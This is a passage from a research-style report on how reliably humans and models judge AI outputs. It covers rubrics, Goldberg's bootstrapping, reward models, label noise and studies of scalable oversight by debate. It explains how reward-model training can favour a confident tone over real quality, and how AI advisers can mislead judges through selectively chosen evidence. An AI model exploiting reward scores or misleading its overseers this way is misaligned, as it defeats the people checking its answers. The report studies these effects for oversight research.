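A rubric can also make a judge consistently wrong. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Seven language models judged the pairs, using both rubrics written by people and rubrics they wrote themselves. Every model matched the established human preference more often with the human rubrics, by 22 to 28 percentage points. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, matched it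 84.9% of the time with human rubrics and 57.8% with its own. The gap could be larger or smaller for human raters.

In one of the pairs, a user had asked for code that would convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, but the model's rubric required particular software libraries and complete coverage. A judge following the model's rubric rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case, and a more careful judge would have made the same mistake more reliably because the error was in the rubric.

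Increasing the number of model-written rubrics from 4 to 32 did not help. The accuracy of one judge, GPT-4o-mini, fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Rubrics from the same model are likely to omit the same requirements, so adding more is unlikely to fix the omissions, just as averaging raters doesn't correct a wrong weighting they all share. Accuracy rose when judges received more of the human-written criteria. These percentages come from deliberately difficult pairs, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers.

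### Replacing raters with models of themselves

Goldberg wanted to improve judgments in situations where nobody knows the right answers. His method was to fit a regression to a clinician's judgments, without using the patients' diagnoses, and then use the regression's predictions in the clinician's place. Such a model applies the clinician's weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G × R_e. Subtracting the clinician's own accuracy gives the model's advantage:

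advantage = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The first term is the gain from removing inconsistency, and the second is the loss from leaving out valid evidence that the person used. For the rater in the worked example, the advantage is 0.144 when C is zero. In the earlier variation, where she also recognised a withdrawn setting and C was 0.30, the advantage falls to about 0.02.

In Goldberg's data, the typical model had an accuracy of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Even when he built each model on a tenth of the patients and tested it on the others, the model was more accurate than the clinician 72% of the time. A model of the average judgment of all 29 clinicians was no more accurate than the average itself (0.33 compared with 0.35), because averaging had already removed most of the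 inconsistency.

Later reviews found the same small but widespread advantage. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that these models slightly improve judgments under almost any realistic conditions. In the meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, mean accuracy was 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the people. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded experiments in which people received feedback or could learn the task. They found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks, and the model was ahead in 42 of them.

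Karelaia and Hogarth's figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because they calculated it from the lens model equation instead of testing each model on new cases. They also found that models had less of an advantage over people when people had to find the cues themselves and when the cues overlapped. Both conditions apply to people who read AI outputs.

Dawes asked whether the models work because they capture a judge's expertise. He compared them with formulas that gave each cue a random weight in the right direction, and with formulas that weighted all cues equally. The table shows the accuracy of each.

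| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

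The models did better than the judges in every row, but equal weights did better still. The judges' weights were on the whole no better than random ones, so their useful knowledge was mostly about which cues to look at and which direction each one pointed. If raters know these two things, a developer could start with an equally weighted rubric. But raters sometimes get the direction wrong, as did the readers who took grammatical errors as a sign of AI writing when they were a sign of a human author.

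A model of the rater can't correct a shared mistake. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about some of the information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) recounts an old agricultural study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with each other, and a model of a typical expert closely matched their predictions, but the model correlated only weakly with the actual yield.

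### Reward models as models of the rater

A reward model resembles Goldberg's models in that the developer fits it to people's judgments without needing to know which answers are right, then uses its scores in place of those judgments. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a reward model should smooth out the raters' random errors and keep the mistakes they share.

In the Bradley-Terry model, random rater errors shrink the score gap between two answers, but a bias shared by most raters can reverse it. Suppose a hesitant answer with a passing test is better than a confident answer without one. If raters know this but choose wrongly 20% of the time, training scores the tested answer ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 points higher. If they choose wrongly 30% of the time, the lead falls to 0.85 points. If instead most raters judge by tone and 70% choose the confident answer, that answer leads by 0.85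 points. Collecting more ratings would make this estimate more precise but would not reverse it.

A reward model can smooth out noise in the ratings even when each pair of answers has only a few, because it learns from thousands of similar pairs and so, in effect, averages over answers instead of raters.

Unlike Goldberg's models, reward models are nonlinear, so they can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as giving weight to a confident tone only when the answer quotes the manual. They may therefore keep valid evidence that a regression would lose. But a large network can also memorise individual wrong labels, which a regression with 11 weights can hardly do. The extra flexibility doesn't always matter much, since the simple model that Sharma and colleagues fitted to HH-RLHF did about as well as a large reward model.

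Reward models also usually pool many raters, whereas Goldberg built most of his models from one clinician each. Pooling lets opposite weights cancel, as in the average of the two raters who disagreed about tone. But when raters want different things, the pooled model may not describe any one rater's preferences.

The analogy is weakest once developers train a language model to raise its reward model scores, because Goldberg's patients did not change their questionnaire answers to suit his models. Suppose a reward model has learned the weights from the worked example, 0.42 for tests and 0.56 for tone. Making an answer's tone more confident by one standard deviation adds 0.56 to its score and nothing to its quality, while the same increase in test evidence adds only 0.42. If both changes are equally easy, training will favor the more confident tone. An accuracy of 0.48, measured on answers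 written before training, would then overstate how well the reward model judges answers written afterward.

### Random and systematic errors in the labels

The share of wrong labels in a dataset is a poor guide to the damage they do. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong in each of two large datasets. In the first, the errors are spread evenly, so 80% of the labels for every kind of pair favor the better answer. A flexible reward model with enough data would learn to rank every kind of pair correctly. In the second, all the errors fall in the quarter of pairs where the worse answer sounds more confident, and 80% of the labels for those pairs are wrong. The same reward model would learn to prefer the more confident answer in those pairs and would rank only 75% of all pairs correctly.

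Scattered errors also do some harm, because real datasets are finite. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, flipped some of the training labels in three datasets and tested reward models on unaltered labels. Their method compares each label with the labels of similar answers and leaves out those that don't fit. On one of the datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, a reward model trained the ordinary way explained 64% of the variance in the test labels, and one trained with the new method explained 77%. Part of this gain may not reflect better rankings, because flipped labels pull predictions toward the middle of the scale, which lowers the explained variance even when the order is right.

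Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels fit in with their neighbours better than wrong ones do. If every rater trusts a confident tone, the wrong labels will fit in too. Their experiments did not include this kind of error. A more direct test would start with pairs for which someone has verified the better answer. Researchers would flip a fifth of the labels at random in one copy of the data, and flip the same number in another copy, always in favour of the more confident answer. They would then train a reward model on each copy and compare the two on verified pairs. If the analogy with models of the rater holds, the second reward model would do worse, and more data would help only the first.

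Pan and colleagues also estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600. The flagged labels aren't necessarily mistakes, because raters will split between two answers that are about equally good, and many of their choices will then conflict with any prediction.

Pan and colleagues may have raised the figure further by labelling each answer separately as good or bad, which would make a good answer that lost to a better one look mislabelled. The label count suggests they did this, because the analysis has twice as many labels as the roughly 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set. The program flagged 48% of the labels in SHP, another dataset built from comparisons, but only 1% to 6% in the three datasets with scores or severity levels for individual answers.

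Disagreement among experts also suggests that some of the apparent noise comes from ambiguity. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them disagreed on about 29% of the pairs. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life, where more than one preference is reasonable.

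The estimate could also be too low, because Cleanlab can't detect a mistake that most raters make. If raters consistently favored confident answers, their labels would match the model's predictions and Cleanlab would flag few of them. Pan and colleagues treated the datasets with the fewest flags as ground truth, but a low count shows only that the labels are predictable.

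## Criteria that the visible evidence cannot settle

Averaging, training and better rubrics improve how raters use the evidence they can see. They achieve little when task predictability (R_e) is low, meaning that this evidence doesn't determine the answer.

### A property of the question and the evidence

Task predictability depends on the criterion, the cues the rater can see and the set of outputs. In the earlier example, 120 of the 200 technical answers were correct. Tone was useless for judging correctness, but a passing test was informative. The table shows what happens when the rating page displays more evidence about the same answers.

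| What the rater sees | R_e | Best possible share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 0 | 60% |
| Tone, and whether a test passes | 0.41 | 70% |
| Tone, tests and the engineers' final results | 1 | 100% |

Whether the same evidence is enough also depends on the criterion. A rater who can tell from a page whether an answer is polite may find nothing on it that shows whether the answer is true.

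Predictability can be low for three reasons. The evidence may exist but not be on the page, as when the right timeout is stated only in a manual. The outcome may be in the future, such as whether a patch will handle next month's traffic. Or informed people may keep disagreeing however much evidence they see, for example about whether a consoling reply is better than a blunt one. The first two reasons limit prediction, while lasting disagreement puts in doubt whether there is a single criterion to predict.

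### Bounds on predictability

An analyst can gauge predictability by giving the raters' evidence to the best available judge, human or machine. If the judge is right 70% of the time, at least 70% accuracy is possible with that evidence, and a better judge might be right more often. For the same reason, if the judge does no better than chance, that doesn't prove the evidence is useless.

The bound fails if the judge has extra information, for example if it is a language model whose training data included the results. The bound is also too high if the analyst picks the best of many judges and reports its score on the same items used to pick it.

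A poorly chosen threshold can make the bound needlessly low. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognised all the proposals that experts had judged sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, an average of 53%. Given the same evidence but a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones, an average of 65%.

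An upper bound requires a second outcome for the same case. Suppose researchers compare pairs of training methods, repeat every comparison with new random numbers, and find that the winner changes in 10% of pairs. No description of the methods could have revealed that part of the result. If one method wins with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a judge who knows p is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If d is the average rate of disagreement, the accuracy of such an ideal judge lies between

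1 − d and (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

which is 90% to 95% here. The higher figure applies if all the comparisons are equally uncertain, and the lower one if some are coin tosses and the rest are certain. Real judges don't know p and may do worse than 90%, but they can't be expected to beat 95%. The formula also works when the criterion is a randomly chosen expert's opinion and d is how often two such experts disagree.

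### Information missing from medical conversations

Physicians who rate medical AI seem to disagree more when the conversation leaves something out. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether AI replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For some cases, a separate panel process had recorded what was uncertain about the user's question.

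| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Raters may be unable to tell whether a suggested dose is safe if the user didn't mention the patient's age. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that providing such missing information could reduce disagreement.

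That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the criteria the physicians applied. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of cases about whether the AI should seek more context. Physicians may differ on how many questions an AI should ask before it answers, and stating the patient's age would avoid that dispute without resolving it. The categories in the table also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

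Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The physicians were judging the reply, not predicting whether a treatment would work. If a criterion requires the AI to admit that the evidence is mixed, they can easily agree on whether it did.

With d at 22.5%, no judge could be expected to match a randomly chosen physician's verdicts more than about 87% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this kind of ceiling helps explain the modest score of GPT-4.1, the language model HealthBench uses as a grader. The ceiling applies to agreement with physicians, not to accuracy. Some disagreements may come from momentary inconsistency or gaps in one physician's knowledge, and a better judge could be right in those cases without matching the physicians more often. No physician rated the same case twice, so the data can't show how many disagreements have these causes.

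### Predicting the results of research

Research ideas are a good test of prediction because someone can eventually run the experiment. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas with the same goal from published papers and removed the results. Judges had to predict which idea in each pair had won on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs they describe as challenging to 25 natural language processing researchers, five for each of five topics. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers.

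| Judge | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 1,585 pairs | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | Pairs from 35 unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The model's score of 77% shows that many descriptions of ideas contain useful evidence of how well the ideas will work, though the experts' results alone might suggest that they contain almost none. Some of the experts' failure therefore looks like a lack of knowledge. For instance, mathematical complexity often misled them into preferring the worse idea.

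The comparison on the 45 pairs is weak evidence, though. The model beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, which could partly be luck, and the figure for the best experts is too high because the researchers picked them using the same pairs.

The experts' agreement could also give a false impression of skill. On average, an expert's choice matched the majority of the five 75.1% of the time. But each expert's own vote counts towards that majority, so five people tossing coins would each match it 69% of the time.

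The 77% figure may overstate how predictable research is before anyone has done it. Researchers write papers after seeing the results, and usually describe the version of an idea that worked. The unpublished ideas are a better test because they can't have been in the model's training data, but there were few of them.

A second study shows how much the lower bound depends on the judge. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. GPT-5 picked the winner 61.1% of the time, while a much smaller model they had trained on such pairs was right 77.1% of the time. If they had tested only GPT-5, the evidence would have looked much less informative. They left out pairs with very similar scores, whose winners are probably harder to predict.

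Researchers can also make an outcome more predictable by running small experiments first. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 experts and 20 language models directed a separate coding agent on eight AI research tasks, with up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The best expert attempts needed about 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best human performance is therefore a poor guide to the most that anyone could learn from the evidence, although this test measures skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, not at predicting their results.

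### What the 77% in TASTE measures

Much AI safety research concerns risks from future systems, so it may be years before there is a result to check a judgment against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used researchers' opinions as the criterion. Ten safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, all written by a language model, from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

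The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the correct answer is the preference of one researcher who felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The best language model in the original tests, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

To get the human figure, Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose preference was used as the label. They then checked whether this person preferred the proposal with the higher score. The two agreed in 77% of comparisons, which covered 85 of the pairs after ties were excluded. The two scores often came from different researchers, so the figure doesn't describe one expert choosing between two proposals. When the same researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this check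 covered only 50 pairs.

The 77% does not measure how well experts predict which research will succeed, because nobody carried out the proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same point about the benchmark.

The figure also does not describe typical proposals. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches that person's taste.

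The 77% isn't a ceiling for models either. If the labels and the comparison scores were equally noisy, a judge could match up to 87% of the labels, according to the formula for two experts. The real limit could be higher, because the labels come from confident judgments made after a discussion and are probably less noisy than the comparison scores.

The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low at first. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The last column of the table adds what would probably settle each one.

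| Main cause | Share | What would probably settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Doing the research |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Agreeing on a criterion |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Showing that work |
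| The text was confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the original question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

The shares are rough because they depend on a language model's reading of the transcripts. Even so, low agreement here clearly doesn't mean the proposals are impossible to judge. Careful reading might have removed a sixth of the disagreements, and a fifth would probably remain even if everyone knew how the research would turn out.

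### When people apply different criteria

In many rating tasks, raters choose the more helpful answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Showing each rater the same answers twice won't reveal these differences, because each can apply their own meaning consistently.

Suppose half the raters judge how informative an answer is and half judge how supportive it is. The two qualities correlate 0.20, and the page reveals both completely. If the developer uses one randomly chosen rater's score as the criterion for each answer, the best prediction is the average of the two qualities, and

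R_e = √((1 + 0.20) / 2) = 0.77

If the developer uses the average of many raters instead, R_e is 1, but a rater who judges informativeness perfectly has a knowledge (G) of 0.77. The same disagreement looks like an unpredictable task in one analysis and like poor knowledge in the other, even though every rater perfectly answered the question they thought they were asked.

Some of these disputes disappear once the developer makes the question more precise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements in two preference datasets by cause, starting from 100 random examples in each. Some requests were vague, and the two answers addressed different but valid readings. In other cases, raters differed in taste, for example about how an answer should be organised. They also often disagreed about which of two refusals was better.

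A developer can clarify a vague request by stating what the user wanted. Matters of taste may have no correct answer, and a majority label then shows only which taste was more common among the raters. Developers could represent these preferences more accurately by recording the share of raters who chose each label, or by training separate models for people who want different things.

### Do raters get worse when the task is less predictable?

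In the meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, task predictability was almost unrelated to knowledge (a correlation of −0.01) and to consistency (0.08) across all settings. People weighted the cues about as well in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. Low accuracy on an unpredictable task is therefore not by itself a sign of poor raters.

Across 45 field settings, by contrast, predictability (R_e) correlated 0.52 with consistency (R_s), though its correlation with knowledge (0.22) was not statistically significant. People may apply their judgment less consistently when the evidence seldom leads to a clear answer. But part of the correlation could be a statistical artefact. Small samples inflate both R_e and R_s, so differences in sample size between the studies would make the two correlate.

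If the relation is real, raters of unpredictable outputs will also tend to be inconsistent. Averaging their ratings would improve accuracy only slightly, because the lens model equation multiplies any improvement in knowledge or consistency by R_e, which is low for these outputs. The table compares the rater from the worked example (knowledge 0.60, consistency 0.70) with an ideal rater who has the same evidence. The comparison assumes normally distributed scores and no residual agreement (C).

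| R_e | Pairs she ranks correctly | Pairs an ideal rater ranks correctly | Pairs on which the ideal rater is at least 75% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 61% | 80% | 61% |
| 0.40 | 55% | 63% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 53% | 56% | 0.1% |

When task predictability (R_e) is 0.20, neither training nor averaging can raise a rater's accuracy above 56%. A developer would do better to spend the money on new evidence, such as the result of running the code.

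### Wide ranges and abstention

If the developer can't supply more evidence, the rating should show how uncertain it is. Among outputs that look the same to an ideal rater, the standard deviation of true quality is √(1 − R_e²) times its standard deviation among all outputs. Suppose true quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A 95% range then extends about 2.4 points on either side of the best estimate when R_e is 0.80, and 3.8 points when it is 0.20. In the second case, a score of 7 without a range would seem far more certain than the evidence allows.

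A rater choosing between two answers can state a probability or abstain. When she should abstain depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither harm nor good, she should answer only when she is more than 75% sure. The last column of the table shows how rarely she would be that sure when predictability is low. Forcing her to choose anyway would add noise to the training data or, if she judges by tone, errors that favor confident answers.

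Abstention helps only if raters know when they are likely to be wrong. Baig and colleagues let researchers skip questions outside their expertise and mark two proposals as about equal. After the discussions, strongly confident researchers agreed with others in 68% of comparisons, compared with 42% for those with medium confidence and 46% for those with weak confidence. But researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons, so a developer who kept just those would lose more than four-fifths of the data. Overall agreement fell from 53% before the discussions to 49% after them.

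Finding the doubtful cases automatically would take less effort, but it may be difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to use features such as the length of the reply to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, their model picked out the disputed one only 58% of the time.

Raters who abstain should also record why. If the reason is "I would need to see the test log", the developer may be able to supply it. If it is "it depends on next year's traffic", the developer should ask for a probability that someone can check later. If it is "it depends on what the user wants", the developer has to decide what the question means before asking anyone else to answer it.

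## Debate, tools and checkable outputs

A rater who abstains because she can't see the manual needs someone to show it to her. That is easy when the question is about one timeout setting, but the evidence on a harder question may be too long to read or too technical for her to interpret. Researchers have therefore had AI systems find the evidence, argue over it, or write answers that people can check more easily. The main risk is that the AI choosing the evidence may be the same one that gave the answer being judged.

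### Testing oversight against experts

Researchers testing such methods need questions that raters can't answer reliably but someone else can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out a design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model is better at the task than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without help from experts, who judge the results only at the end.

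Bowman and colleagues also ran the first test of this design, using existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants talked with an AI assistant while answering 100 four-option multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic and professional subjects. The other group answered QuALITY questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question.

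| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, answers pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help made both individual and pooled answers more accurate. Pooling cancels out much of the inconsistency in people's answers, so the model did more than make them more consistent.

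Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the original five members of each group, who did far better than the rest without the model, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. They couldn't rule out cheating, but thought that these two people were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. If so, a capable person could answer most of the questions from what was already on the page. In that case, the model mainly improved the others' knowledge, by supplying facts or finding the right passage, and did little to improve task predictability.

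The participants saw the correct answer after each question, which raters of AI outputs seldom do, and each task had only four participants. In two later studies, Recchia and colleagues gave some participants more help than a plain conversation with a model, but the extra help produced no overall advantage in either study. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwiching design to people who lack the expertise to specify the software they want or to check what a model has built.

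### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right.

Suppose two models debate the default timeout in one version of a software library. One answers thirty seconds and the other sixty, and the judge cannot see the manual. Each model writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. Each quotes a line from the manual that gives its answer, and a program confirms that both lines are there. In the next round, the model arguing for thirty seconds replies that the sixty-second line comes from a chapter on a later version, and quotes the chapter's heading. The judge could only have guessed from the answers alone, but now has a good reason to choose thirty seconds.

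A model trained through debate would earn its reward by winning. Irving and colleagues argued that this favors honesty if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments so far have tested only whether people choose the right answer after reading a debate.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

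### Arguments about a text the judge can read

Early experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), professional writers argued for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions, supporting each answer with quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times as large if the answer was wrong. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers.

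Workers who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong answer. Quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%, but workers who saw both quotations and arguments were right only 68% to 72% of the time. Majority votes were also most accurate with quotations alone, so individual inconsistency doesn't explain why the arguments failed to help.

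The study also found that workers mistakenly favored longer arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length.

The arguments in that study didn't respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and quotations answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Those who also saw arguments got 72.8% right, or 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant.

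In both experiments, the judges could look at the story and the quotations whether or not they saw arguments. The arguments could therefore help only by improving the judges' knowledge or attention, and they improved neither. The quotations probably helped by directing attention, because an expert with unlimited time would have found the same lines by reading the whole story.

### Quotations from a text the judge cannot read

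Debate did better once researchers hid the story from the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, acted as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

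In 91% of debates, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before reading any arguments, so the questions gave them almost no evidence. The quotations must therefore have greatly increased task predictability. The better half of the judges each scored at least 90% on human debates. These scores suggest that the transcripts usually contained enough evidence to settle the question, although they overstate the judges' skill because the researchers ranked them on the same debates.

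Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant. In these tests, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted 127 characters of new evidence per round of debate, compared with 362 for human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from stronger AI debaters. For each argument, the researchers generated 16 drafts and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one trained judges answered 47 questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% on a separate set of questions with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

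Pooling several judges' verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Much of the remaining error therefore varied from judge to judge. But Khan and colleagues point out that pooling may have cancelled debaters' mistakes as well as judges', so the gain isn't a reliable measure of the judges' inconsistency.

Researchers can't easily tell why judges do better with debate than with consultancy. An opponent may quote something the adviser would have left out, which makes the task more predictable. Or the opponent may explain why a quotation proves little, which improves the judge's knowledge. To separate these effects, researchers could show some judges all the quotations from a debate without the arguments. Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with language models as judges. These judges were most accurate when debaters could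 only quote, less accurate when debaters could quote and argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. Human judges may have relied on quotations too, since 81% of those surveyed said they mostly used them to decide.

### What a persuasive adviser leaves out

Verifying a quotation proves that it is genuine but doesn't show whether it is representative. An adviser can mislead a judge by presenting only some of the accurate quotations, and adding more quotations chosen this way may make the judge's verdicts worse.

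Selection changes the value of evidence. Suppose a manual has five passages that bear on each answer, and half the answers are correct. Each passage independently supports a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. A model defending an answer shows a supporting passage if there is one, and an opponent shows a contrary passage if there is one.

| What the judge sees | Best possible share of correct verdicts |
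|---|---|
| One passage chosen at random | 75% |
| One passage chosen by the answer's defender | 58% |
| One passage from the defender and one from an opponent | 66% |
| All five passages | 89% |

The passage a debater quotes to defend an answer is weak evidence, because 83% of wrong answers have at least one passage in their favor. Adding an opponent helps, but one passage from each side is less informative than one chosen at random. Further rounds help more, because a debater with only one good passage soon runs out of evidence. This fits a finding by Michael and colleagues that judges had stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong.

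A rater who doesn't allow for how evidence was selected can become less accurate when given more of it, even if the extra evidence has some value. Suppose she sees only test results, which have a weight of 0.60 in predicting quality. She weighs them properly with a consistency of 0.80, so her accuracy is 0.48. The developer then adds quotations chosen by a persuasive model, which are uncorrelated with the test results and deserve a weight of 0.20. Task predictability (R_e) rises from 0.60 to 0.63. If her consistency stays the same but she gives the quotations twice as much weight as the test results, her knowledge (G) falls from 1 to 0.71 and her accuracy falls to 0.36. With the right weights, her accuracy would have risen to 0.51.

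No study has measured such a fall in G, but the consultancies of Michael and colleagues show a similar pattern. Their judges saw more of the story in human consultancies than in human debates (5.8% compared with 3.5%) but still made more mistakes. Judges accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time when the human consultant defended it.

Both research teams also read the transcripts of wrong verdicts and labelled the causes. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts with each cause, and a verdict could have more than one cause. The figures from Michael and colleagues are for human debaters and consultants, and are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format.

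| Cause | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Side defending the right answer used its evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge was inattentive | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |

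In the first two rows, the judge usually lacked the evidence needed to decide, which is a problem of task predictability. False intuitions reflect a lack of knowledge. Inattention is harder to classify, because a judge who missed a clear point might notice it on another day or miss it every time. Showing some judges the same transcript twice would settle this, but neither team did.

In debate, the judge relies largely on the opponent, rather than on asking questions, to expose selective evidence. This works only if the opponent finds the passage that was left out, and even skilled human debaters often failed to do that with a short story. Finding the relevant evidence could be much harder when it is spread across hundreds of scientific papers.

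### Debates about real-world claims

Judges had no earlier opinions about the stories, but people do have opinions about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 factual claims about the disease, with 34 judges who held mainstream views of it and 34 who were skeptics. The AI advisers had reference sources and cited them. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

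Rahman and colleagues also report that final verdicts correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. This correlation is accuracy (r_a) in the lens model. They did not record the cues in each transcript or show anyone the same transcript twice, so r_a can't be split into its components.

The paper's abstract describes an improvement of 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views. That figure is the difference between their final accuracy under debate and under consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 7.5. The harm came from one-sided persuasion. When judges from either group started out right and a consultant argued for the wrong answer, they were still right at the end only 49% of the time. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change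 and puts debate's overall advantage over consultancy at 4% to 10%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters argued from what they already knew, with no hidden source text. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

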